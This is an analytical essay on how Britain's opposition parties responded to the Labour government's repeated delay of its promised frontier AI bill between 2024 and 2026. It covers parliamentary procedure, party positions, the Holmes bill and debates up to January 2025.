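# Britain's opposition parties and the delay of frontier AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

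## The promised bill and the ways Parliament can challenge a delay

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 with a manifesto, *Change* (Labour Party, 2024), that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2026 no minister had brought a bill to do this to Parliament. Andy Burnham had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Burnham's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was arguing against such a law. On 6 December Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release and warned that a country that legislated might lose access to the newest ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*).

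The Conservative Party, the official opposition, rarely criticised the government for delaying its promised AI bill. Governments often postpone manifesto promises, but opposition parties usually draw attention to it. Until the summer of 2026, most of the complaints came from elsewhere in Parliament, and most went no further than complaint. How unusual this is depends on what the bill would have done and what an opposition can do about a bill that has not been introduced.

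### What ministers said the bill would do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary by 2026. A handful of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that tests these models for dangerous capabilities, with the developers' cooperation. Labour inherited this arrangement from the Conservative government, which had secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to let the institute test new systems before the public used them (Pinsent Masons, 2024). In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the Commons, the AI minister said that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, but that ministers had spent the previous weeks working with the companies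 and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models (Narayan, 2026). Access is insecure if ministers must keep negotiating for it, which is a good part of the case for a statute. The risk of losing access is also an argument against a statute, because officials feared that a new regulator could make the institute lose its early sight of American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

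Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary after the election, proposed a fairly demanding statutory code in February 2024, while still in opposition. Companies would have had to share test data with the government, tell it when they planned systems above a certain level of capability, and run safety tests under independent oversight. *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, described that plan in July 2024, when the new government set out its programme. The King's Speech, which opens a parliamentary session and lists the bills the government intends to introduce, named no AI bill and said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

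In office, Kyle described a narrower law. He told technology firms that it would not be a "Christmas tree bill", on which everybody hangs a favourite measure, according to Computing. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it would do two things: make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, outside the direct control of a ministry. Kyle told a conference in November 2024 that the testing agreements were working but needed legal force for the leading developers, Tech Monitor reported. A month later he assured lawmakers that the legal version would be no stricter than the voluntary one, according to *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024). In February 2025 a ministerial statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, still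 promised "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the commitments companies made at an international summit in Seoul.

The bill would mainly have changed what happens when a company refuses to have a model tested. Under the voluntary agreements, a developer could keep a model from the institute without breaking the law, but the bill was expected to require it to hand the model over for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. These accounts described no power for the institute to block a release. They also left open which models the bill would cover, which the government meant to decide after a consultation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The bill was small for such a large subject, so a critic could as easily think it too weak to fight for as too risky to pass, and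 would stay silent in either case.

### A bill that nobody introduces

After its formal first reading, an ordinary government bill goes through several stages in Parliament, and a minister has to defend its wording at each one. MPs debate the principle at second reading and can vote on it. A committee goes through the text clause by clause, the whole House can amend it again at report stage, and MPs can vote a last time at third reading. The bill then goes through much the same stages in the other House.

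If ministers never introduce a bill, Parliament cannot vote on it at second reading or amend its clauses. This shaped most of the events described below, and it heavily favours the government. Ministers need a majority at every stage to pass a bill, but they can hold one back without anyone's approval.

Ministers kept postponing the bill without formally withdrawing the pledge, which also spared the government embarrassment and made the delay hard to vote against. In early 2025, when fear of a hostile reaction from Washington was among the reported reasons for delay, Labour sources disagreed about whether a draft existed. One senior source said there were "no hard proposals", while another said a bill had been ready before Christmas, according to Computing. At the Labour conference in autumn 2026, Narayan declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead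 the world on frontier AI safety*). By December, the government's position was that international agreement should come first and dedicated legislation afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Anyone who wanted a vote therefore had to create an occasion for one. The King's Speech comes closest to providing one, because MPs debate it over several days and can vote on amendments expressing regret at what it leaves out. The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) explains that the Speaker gives priority to the official opposition's amendments, both to motions and to bills. But the King's Speech comes only once a session, and the rest of the time members had to choose among the tools below.

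| Tool | Who controls it | Can it force a vote? | Can it compel ministers to legislate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written and oral questions | Any MP or peer can ask, within limits on numbers and time | No | No |
| Urgent question (Commons) | The Speaker grants or refuses it | No | No |
| Opposition day | The two largest opposition parties | Yes | Not in its usual form |
| Amendment to another bill | Any member can propose one; in the Commons the Speaker selects | Yes, once selected or moved | Only if both Houses accept it |
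| Select committee inquiry | The committee's members | No | No |
| Private member's bill | The sponsoring MP or peer, within scarce time | Yes, if time allows | No, though it can itself become law |

### The tools one by one

Parliamentary questions take little effort and put the government's position on record, but they cannot force the government to change it. At the weekly session with the prime minister, the Leader of the Opposition may ask up to six questions and the leader of the second-largest opposition party usually gets two, so a Conservative leader could have raised the missing bill on any Wednesday. Written questions take even less effort. Ministers are expected to answer them but choose what to say. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Eight days later a junior minister, Clark (2025), in *AI Security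 Institute*, answered that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

An urgent question brings a minister to the Commons the same day. According to the Hansard Society, the minister has three minutes to respond, the shadow minister two and the third party's spokesperson one, and backbenchers then join in. A bill's failure to appear would not usually qualify as urgent, because the Speaker looks for something that has just happened. A leak about a new postponement might qualify, as might an accident involving an AI system.

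Opposition days are the strongest tool an opposition party has in its own right. Standing Order 14, as published by UK Parliament, allots twenty of them in each session, seventeen to the Leader of the Opposition and three to the leader of the second-largest opposition party. On those days the opposition's subject takes precedence over government business, and the debate can end in a division, which records how each MP voted. The vote seldom changes policy, because party managers instruct their MPs how to vote and the government nearly always has a majority, as tutor2u's *Universal credit* (2021) observes. A government that loses the vote can usually ignore the motion. It cannot ignore a rarer kind of motion that sets aside parliamentary time for a particular bill, according to Wikiwand's *Opposition day*. If that motion passes, the bill reaches the floor of the House even if ministers dislike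 it. An opposition that wanted frontier AI rules could have drafted its own bill and tried this, but it would still have needed a majority.

Under the existing rule, a Conservative debate on AI would have used one of the party's seventeen opposition days. A Liberal Democrat debate would have used a third of that party's allowance, some of which it is expected by convention to share with smaller parties. Evans (2024), a former Commons clerk, calculated in *A House more divided* that a fairer split after the 2024 election would have given the Conservatives about eleven days and the Liberal Democrats six. The same standing order sets aside a further thirty-five days for backbench business, according to UK Parliament. A cross-party committee chooses the subjects for those days, and the motions do not bind ministers either.

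Amendments to other bills come closest to making law, but an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill it changes. For frontier AI, the most useful bill was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the protection of essential services and the reporting of serious cyber incidents. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding the words "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. This was a probing amendment, meant to make a minister explain what a clause covers. Clement-Jones also wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of a similar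 clause from an MP in the governing Labour Party, under which regulations could let ministers order a shutdown in "an AI security or operational emergency".

Ministers can use the same route, and did in October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a government amendment of 19 October as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Smith's article is an opinion piece opposing the clause, and the power's reach will depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write. Even on Smith's reading, the clause falls short of the 2024 pledge, because it reaches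 developers through the security of essential services and lets ministers decide whether to impose any duty.

Select committees take evidence and publish recommendations, and by convention the government replies. Even a favourable reply may not lead to legislation. In January 2025, the government answered a report on AI governance by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult "shortly", and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). No bill followed. Reports can also lead to debates. In November 2024, peers debated one on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The minister restated the government's promise of binding requirements but gave no enforceable date, according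 to the record in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

The remaining option is a private member's bill, which a backbencher or peer can introduce without waiting for ministers. It gives Parliament a text to debate when the government has not published one. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI regulation bill this way in November 2023, months before Labour's manifesto. But the Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a session for such bills, and opponents can talk until the sitting ends. A bill that has passed the Lords still needs an MP to sponsor it and a slot on one of those Fridays. Without the government's help, a private member's bill mostly serves to show what a law could look like.

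### Why the Commons was hopeless and the Lords was not

Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in July 2024. Full Fact's *The 2024 general election* (2024) explains that some outlets reported 412 because they counted the Speaker, a former Labour MP. The Conservatives won 121, the Liberal Democrats 72, the Scottish National Party nine, Reform UK five and the Greens four, according to UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. The non-Labour side had 231 MPs, including Plaid Cymru, the independents and the Northern Irish members whom ElectionGuide (2024) lists, but excluding Sinn Féin, whose seven MPs do not take their seats.

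That is a gap of 180. Even if all 231 of those members, from Reform to the Greens, had backed the same motion on frontier AI, around ninety Labour MPs would still have had to vote with them. Low attendance did not help the opposition much. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that, during the cyber bill's later Commons stages, MPs rejected two amendments on other subjects by 258 votes to 151 and by 246 to 162. Fewer than two-thirds of Labour's MPs were enough to win both votes comfortably.

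Voters do not choose the Lords, so the landslide changed little there. In the summer of 2024 the Conservatives were still the largest party, with roughly 275 peers to Labour's 180 or so. The Liberal Democrats had about 80, and there were about 180 crossbenchers, who belong to no party. No party had a majority, and the Conservatives could sometimes defeat the government almost unaided. They did so on 9 July 2025, by 265 votes to 247, on an amendment to the bill to remove hereditary peers. Conservatives cast 246 of the winning votes, according to UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025). That bill later reduced their advantage. Of the 85 hereditary members still sitting when it completed its passage in March 2026, 44 were Conservatives and four were Labour, the House of Lords Library found, though some of them returned as life peers.

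A defeat in the Lords is not final, because the government can use its Commons majority to remove the amendment. The bill then travels between the Houses until they agree. MPs considered the Lords' changes to the cyber bill on 24 November 2026, and peers were due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Still, a Lords defeat obliges ministers to come back to the Commons with an answer, which no question or committee report can do, and peers used that power repeatedly over AI and copyright in 2025. Conservative peers had the votes to do the same for frontier AI whenever a suitable bill came along, and a Lords rebellion was much harder to win without them.

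### What counts as acquiescence

Acquiescence here means leaving a government decision unchallenged, or challenging it only in words, when stronger parliamentary means were available. Not everyone had stronger means. The four Green MPs had no opposition days of their own and could do little more than object in words, and a select committee that recommends a bill has done about as much as a committee can. The Conservatives had many more options, with seventeen opposition days a session and the largest group in the Lords. A party that forces a division has challenged the government even if it loses by 180 votes, because every MP's position is then on record.

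An MP could acquiesce in the delay without agreeing with it, since acquiescence is conduct and agreement is an opinion about whether the bill should come at all, or come yet. A Conservative who thought that AI rules would drive away investment had a reason to keep quiet, but so did an MP who wanted the bill but wanted a debate on hospital waiting lists more. An opposition party could also agree with the delay and still attack it, because it can criticise the government for breaking a promise whatever it thinks of the promise. Division lists and order papers can therefore establish who acquiesced, but not why. Evidence of their reasons has to come from what the parties said they wanted, beginning before Labour took office.

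## 2023 to July 2024: what each party said about AI rules before the election

Before the election, Labour and the Conservatives disagreed mainly about when to regulate frontier AI. By February 2024 the Conservative government had accepted in print that the few companies building the most powerful models would eventually need binding rules, and by April its officials had reportedly started work on them. Labour said it would act at once. The Liberal Democrats wanted broader rules than either party, as did the Conservative peer whose AI bill the Lords passed that spring.

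### The Conservatives: principles first, a law eventually

Rishi Sunak's government set out its AI policy in a white paper in March 2023. It proposed no AI regulator and very little new law. It asked existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. The government reasoned that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on how people use it, and that a regulator who knows the field is best placed to judge that use.

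This works poorly for a model that has thousands of uses. Ministers acknowledged this in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), their response to the white paper consultation. A flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm across the whole economy, and the model would not fit neatly within any single regulator's remit. In the response's example, a fictional accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model, which had learned from biased hiring data. A rejected applicant can usually bring a discrimination claim only against the accountancy firm, which did not build the model and may be unable to fix it.

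The government relied on promises from AI developers. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models for the most extreme risks before release. The new AI Safety Institute would do the British testing, but it was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) cited a Politico report from April that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. When MPs asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, which models the institute would test before release, she did not confirm any.

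In its February 2024 response, the government had already described what might replace these promises. Ministers expected that every country would "in time" want binding rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A British law would apply above a threshold, which ministers would adjust as the technology changed. They suggested basing it on the computing power used to train a model and the model's results on tests of risky capabilities. Developers above the threshold might have to manage risks in a prescribed way, disclose information about their training data, or meet corporate governance standards. Ministers also asked at what stage it could be necessary to pause a model's development.

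Ministers set demanding conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards had to be inadequate, voluntary measures had to look unreliable, and existing legal powers had to fall short. Ministers also had to find a targeted measure that would reduce the risk considerably without unduly harming innovation and competition. All of these conditions had to be met at the same time, ministers would judge whether they were, and none had a numerical threshold or a date. A government could therefore have delayed a bill for years while still following this policy.

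Even so, the Financial Times reported in April 2024 that officials were starting to draft legislation. Bloomberg's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024) reported that the work was at an early stage and that no consultation was expected until after France hosted an AI conference in late 2024 or early 2025. Under the plans, developers of the most advanced models would have had to share their algorithms with the government and prove that they had carried out safety tests, according to City A.M.'s *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models like ChatGPT*.

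These reports rest on unnamed sources, and nobody published a draft. But the department did not deny them. Its spokesperson repeated that it would not rush, then pointed to the "targeted binding measures" it had outlined in February. Labour probably inherited some policy work and a rough timetable, but little that a minister could have taken to Parliament that summer. The timetable suggests that a re-elected Conservative government would have been consulting on a frontier law in 2025, the year Labour kept postponing its own.

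### Labour in opposition: a statutory code, urgently

Labour mainly criticised Sunak for describing an enormous danger and then declining to legislate against it. Before Bletchley, Sunak had warned that AI could pose a risk of human extinction and also told countries not to "rush to regulate". Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, later called this position incoherent. Kyle, then Labour's science spokesman, wanted binding requirements instead. Frontier companies would have to give notice of powerful models, test them under independent oversight and protect their information tightly, according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*.

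Kyle developed this into the plan for a statutory code in February 2024. Labour wanted to avoid repeating the mistake politicians had made with social media, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. National Technology News' *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government* reported that Kyle told the BBC companies would have to release all of their test data. The Bletchley agreement let developers choose what to share, whereas Kyle's code would have required them to tell the government when they were planning a powerful model and later to share all the test results, including unfavourable ones. Independent oversight would have addressed companies' commercial incentive to run easy tests on their own models.

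The plan did not set a threshold for which planned models developers would have to report. Nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist, and the government noted in its own response that developers often do not know what a model can do before they test it. A duty to report planned models therefore needs a substitute measure, such as computing power. The Conservatives had proposed one, but Kyle's published plan did not specify any. These accounts of the plan also did not mention a power to stop a release.

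Labour was much clearer about how soon it would act. On 21 February 2024 Kyle asked Donelan in the Commons why she was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). He pointed out that the United States and the European Union had already made reporting mandatory for frontier AI. In March, Baroness Twycross told the Lords from Labour's front bench that a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay". In May, Labour's Lord Leong promised that it would "urgently introduce binding regulation" (Hansard, *Third Reading*, 2024). On 12 June, three weeks before polling day, Kyle said Labour would also put the AI Safety Institute "on a statutory footing", as Davies reported from London Tech Week in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (2024).

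### Lord Holmes's bill

Labour's frontline speakers made two of those promises during debates on somebody else's bill. Lord Holmes had introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill after ministers left AI legislation out of the King's Speech of November 2023. Its nine clauses, which UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* sets out in full, did the following:

- Clause 1 required ministers to create an AI Authority. It would check that existing regulators took account of AI, look for gaps between them, review older laws on matters such as product safety, monitor risks across the economy and accredit auditors. Ministers could later change these functions, or dissolve the authority altogether.
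- Clause 2 gave the authority principles to consider. Five came from the government's white paper. Others concerned thorough testing, discrimination, and keeping burdens on business in proportion to the benefits.
- Clause 3 provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on real customers, on a small scale and under a regulator's eye.
- Clause 4 required any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer, with a duty to ensure that the business used it safely and without bias.
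- Clause 5 covered data and labelling. Anyone training AI would have to give the authority a record of the outside data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent. Suppliers would have to label AI products and attach health warnings, and businesses would have to admit accredited auditors.
- Clause 6 required the authority to consult the public over the long term about the risks and opportunities of AI.
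- Clause 7 defined AI very broadly, as technology that interprets data by automated means and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. It expressly included generative AI.
- Clause 8 let ministers create offences and fines by regulation, with the approval of both Houses.
- Clause 9 applied the bill to the whole United Kingdom from the day it became law.

Holmes wanted to help people who had already encountered AI without knowing it, such as job applicants rejected by an automated system. No clause in his bill mentioned frontier models, set a capability threshold, or gave the AI Safety Institute a right to test anything before release. An accountancy firm with a chatbot would have needed an AI officer on the same terms as OpenAI, although Holmes stressed that the role need not be a full-time job. Labour's plan would not have applied to the accountancy firm.

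| | Conservative outline, February 2024 | Labour's plans, February to June 2024 | Holmes bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has new duties | The few developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers planning models above a certain capability | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI |
| Main duties | Undecided, perhaps risk management and disclosure | Report planned models, share test data, test under independent oversight | Appoint an AI officer, label products, record training data, admit auditors |
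| Central body | Undecided | AI Safety Institute, with a basis in law | A new AI Authority |
| When | Once ministers judged their conditions met | "Urgently" | As soon as it passed, with most details in later regulations |

The Holmes bill would have required ministers to make the regulations setting up the authority, the AI officers and the labelling rules, but it gave no deadline for any of them. A government that disliked the law could have been slow to carry it out.

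### The Lords debate of March 2024

Peers debated the bill at second reading on 22 March 2024 (Hansard, *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024). Holmes asked what ministers expected to know in twelve months that they did not already know. Most speakers agreed with him that it was time to legislate, but they disagreed mainly about the authority.

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said she could not support the bill because she disagreed with the concept of an AI authority. She also warned against copying the European Union and rushing into detailed law for a general-purpose technology. Her larger worry was that a law meant to restrain the biggest developers might protect them from competition, because big companies can afford to comply with extensive rules and small ones often cannot. She added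 that attention to "existential sci-fi scenarios" had led to too narrow a view of AI safety. She wanted the government to improve access to computing power and help more start-ups grow out of university research.

Stowell supported some regulation. She wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models, as long as the tests did not keep new firms out of the market, and she wanted existing regulators to have the powers to hold technology companies to account. She also thought the government should update copyright law. Her objection to Holmes's authority was therefore not an objection to a narrow frontier bill like the one Labour had in mind, although she did not say whether the tests should be compulsory.

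Conservative backbenchers were divided on the bill. Of the seven who spoke besides Holmes, four broadly welcomed it, while Stowell and two others objected to a single authority or doubted that it was time for one. Lord Fairfax of Cameron wanted a stronger and better-funded regulator than Holmes did. He also mentioned a suspicion that ministers were avoiding legislation so as not to upset the companies while the AI Safety Institute was gaining access to their models. In 2026, officials under Labour reportedly had the same worry about upsetting the companies.

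The opposition parties welcomed the bill but wanted different things from AI regulation. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, called the bill "a really good start". He wanted risk-based rules across the economy, further rules for particular sectors such as financial services, and international standards for testing and audit. Twycross supported the bill's principles but said that Labour remained "open-minded" about the solution. She promised that Labour would require safety reports from frontier developers, which the bill did not require. Labour never committed to Holmes's authority, so it did not break a promise when it dropped the idea in office.

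Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, answered that legislating too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. The bill nevertheless completed its Lords stages on 10 May. Peers passed it without a division, as they usually do with private members' bills, so there is no record of how many supported it against the government's wishes. The general election ended the session before the Commons could consider it, and Holmes had to reintroduce it in March 2025, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records.

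### The Commons committee's last report

In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, and warned that otherwise no law was likely before late 2025. The bill would at least have required regulators to take account of the white paper's principles. Donelan told the committee in December that there would be no AI bill before the election, though she accepted that "every Government will have to legislate eventually".

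The committee's last report before the election, published on 28 May 2024, was more cautious. The committee's eleven members were six Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one Scottish National Party MP. They concluded that the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing powers proved insufficient. This position was close to the Conservative government's and much weaker than Kyle's. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair, said that the existing regulators were the right starting point, but that ministers should be able to legislate quickly if any regulator lacked powers, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

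The committee was firmer about making ministers explain their reasoning. It wanted the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a level of computing power or model performance, and to lay a review before Parliament every three months on whether the trigger had been reached. This would have added the measurements missing from the February response, which gave only conditions. It would also have helped any opposition that wanted to challenge a delay, because MPs could have questioned each quarterly statement that the conditions were still unmet.

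The committee also addressed the Bletchley agreement, writing that the institute's mission would be undermined if it could not get unreleased models. It asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. It judged the £10 million that ministers had set aside for regulators' work on AI "clearly insufficient". Split equally among fourteen regulators, the money would have given each the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. The Labour government answered the report in January 2025 with its promise to consult.

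### The manifestos, and what each party could later complain about

Open Rights Group's *What we learnt from the manifestos* found that most of the June 2024 manifestos mentioned AI and that the parties wrote at length about its benefits. CMS's *How might AI be regulated following the UK general election?* (2024) compared the pledges of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and Reform UK. Only Labour promised anything specifically about frontier models.

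The Independent reported Labour's pledge alongside a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes and a new office to help regulators keep up with technology. The pledge left out the test data, advance notice and independent oversight that were in the plan behind it, and it set no date. Kyle could therefore keep to its wording with a much milder law than the one he had described in February, and his later assurance that the law would be no stricter than the voluntary code broke no manifesto promise. To accuse Labour of breaking its word on speed, critics had to quote what Kyle, Twycross and Leong had said in Parliament.

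The Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors, according to Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024). This was consistent with what Clement-Jones had told the Lords, and it left the party free to attack Labour for doing nothing. But a narrow frontier bill would have delivered only a small part of what the party wanted, so it had less reason to make that bill its main demand, and its later policy remained broader. The Greens wanted a cautious approach to regulating AI, as Computer Weekly also reported, along with a Digital Bill of Rights. They could likewise object to the absence of rules without having asked for Labour's version. Reform UK's manifesto did not promise rules for frontier developers, so the party could mock Labour for breaking its promise or oppose the promise itself without contradicting the manifesto.

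The Conservatives offered investment in computing power and more use of AI in public services, but no AI bill. They had spent a year arguing that Britain should not hurry, so a Conservative who demanded immediate legislation in late 2024 would have had to explain what had changed since May. The party also could not easily oppose frontier rules in principle, because its own ministers had published the case for them. Its one consistent option was to press Labour repeatedly to say which companies were handing over their models before release. The party's February 2024 response had made legislation depend partly on whether developers could be trusted to keep their voluntary promises.

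## July 2024 to June 2025: the bill is postponed and the Conservatives attack regulation

Labour announced AI legislation in its first King's Speech, but a year later ministers had published neither a bill nor the consultation that was supposed to come first. In the Commons, Andrew Griffith and then Alan Mak, as Conservative shadow technology secretaries, attacked Labour for following the European Union on AI. In the Lords, Conservative spokesmen asked at least three times when the bill would come or what it would do.

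| Date | Ministers in public | Unnamed sources | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | Will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | | Shadow science secretary warns against "premature regulation" |
| November and December 2024 | Kyle promises a law within a year | Private target of a bill before Christmas (reported in February) | Conservatives on the science committee ask about investment and tax |
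| January 2025 | Consultation to come "shortly" | | Mak attacks computing cuts and energy policy; a Lords spokesman asks for the bill's timeline |
| February 2025 | Still refining the proposals | No bill before the summer, because of Donald Trump | Lords spokesman asks whether there is "actually a plan" |
| April to June 2025 | Consultation later in the year; a "comprehensive" bill | Next King's Speech perhaps in May 2026, and no bill before it | Lords spokesman asks again about scope, timing and purpose |

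### The King's Speech and the charge of "EU-style" rules

On 17 July 2024 the King announced that ministers would look for a suitable law to bind the developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The official text, *The King's Speech 2024*, names a bill in brackets beside the preceding promise, on employment rights, but not beside the AI promise. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, found it odd that the government's background notes did not list an AI bill either. The firm still thought one might arrive fairly soon, because the Conservatives had reportedly been preparing a law before the election. But ministers had promised only to look for legislation, without giving a title or a date, so it would be hard to show later that they had broken the promise.

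Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a bill similar to the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for many uses of AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing doubted that any British law would be as comprehensive.

Nine days after the speech, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan to help the economy and public services make more use of AI. These were opportunities the country "cannot afford to miss", according to the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). Kyle's next major statement to the Commons about AI, in January, was about Clifford's plan, not the bill.

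Writing on the website ConservativeHome in or around August 2024, Griffith accused Labour of three technology policy mistakes in three weeks: cancelling £1.3 billion of planned spending on AI research and supercomputing, "confirming it intends to impose EU-style regulations on AI", and talking about new laws for online speech. He thought cancelling the computing money was arguably the worst. He argued that premature AI rules would only "chill development and drive AI firms and executives to other countries", and that Britain had more to lose from this than EU countries did because it had the third-largest AI industry in the world.

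The comparison with the EU exaggerated what Labour had promised. The EU's law covers AI in recruitment, medical devices and much else, while the King's Speech mentioned only the developers of the most powerful models. Griffith also left out that his own party had outlined a similar law in February. His word "premature" was consistent with that outline, under which ministers would legislate only once they judged that voluntary promises were failing. But Conservatives who thought legislation was premature had little reason to complain when Labour failed to legislate, since Labour was doing what Griffith had asked.

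### The end of 2024: a deadline that was never public

At the end of 2024, opposition MPs had no firm public deadline to hold Kyle to. In November he said he would bring in the legislation within the next year, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). That month, *UK's AI funding experiment foreshadows likely legislative approach* (Hersey, 2024) described a promise to legislate in the government's first year, meaning by July 2025. Unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian about a stricter target, a bill before Christmas, two months after ministers had missed it.

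MPs had a chance to question Kyle on 3 December 2024, when he gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had a new membership and a Labour chair, Chi Onwurah. The transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), contains his fullest public case for the bill. He praised Rishi Sunak for founding the AI Safety Institute and said that frontier AI had become so powerful that "the time has come" to give the voluntary code legal force. He thought no MP could go on television and justify leaving such power to a voluntary arrangement among the companies. He also wanted the institute to be independent enough that no minister, "including me", could interfere with it.

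Only Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked about the bill, and she asked what it would contain. Nobody asked when it would come, and the minister responsible promised the cross-party committee a law without giving a date. The two Conservatives present, former ministers George Freeman and Kit Malthouse, asked about private investment in research, regional clusters, skills, and what higher national insurance would cost laboratories. Freeman said it was nice to hear so much "continuity of mission" between the two governments. The session covered the whole department in about two hours, so the Conservatives' silence on one bill does not prove much about their opinions.

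### January 2025: Mak complains about a different delay

Kyle presented the finished action plan to the Commons on 13 January 2025. His statement covered data centres, computing power, energy and skills, but did not mention the frontier bill. By then Mak had replaced Griffith as shadow secretary of state, and Hansard (2025) records his reply in full.

Mak said that Labour was "squandering" the position the Conservatives had built. He brought up the cancelled £1.3 billion, blamed Labour's energy policy for taking the country "to the brink of blackouts", and complained about higher national insurance and two new public bodies. He said the previous government had kept Britain out of the EU's "anti-growth regulatory regime" and asked Kyle to rule out aligning with the EU on AI. Kyle did not answer that question.

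Mak complained about the delay to the action plan, which he said Labour had finished in September, planned to publish in November, and then postponed "again and again". He called the result "slow, uninspiring and not good enough for Britain". He did not mention the promised bill, which was also late by Labour's private timetable. He claimed credit for the Bletchley summit, where companies had agreed to let the government test their models before release, but he did not ask which companies were doing so. He later summarised the speech on his website, repeating his complaints about computing, energy, tax and the EU.

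His strongest charge, on computing, was open to dispute. Kyle replied that the Conservatives had announced the supercomputer without ever allocating the money, so there was nothing to cut. Griffith's article partly supports Kyle, because it described the £1.3 billion as a plan for the next spending review period, and the Treasury had yet to hand out that money. Still, researchers had been expecting the machine, and Clifford's own report supported more public computing power, so the Conservatives had a fair point about the policy even if they overstated the commitment.

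Eight Conservative backbenchers spoke after Mak. Three asked about copyright and two about a report that the Chancellor was using AI to sort her correspondence. The others asked about the supercomputer, investment in technology companies, and a proposed data centre on green belt land. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson, Victoria Collins, said that safety and innovation had to go "hand in hand" and called for guardrails, but neither she nor any other MP raised the bill during the statement. Onwurah welcomed the plan, and two months later complained about the bill's absence.

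Three days later the Lords discussed the same statement, and this time a Conservative asked about the planned AI bill. Lord Markham, replying from the front bench, wanted to know its timeline and said "It needs to be quick" to keep up with events (Hansard, 16 January 2025). His position was much closer to Labour's old one than to Griffith's. Lord Vallance, the science minister, restated the manifesto commitment to binding requirements for the most powerful models but gave no date.

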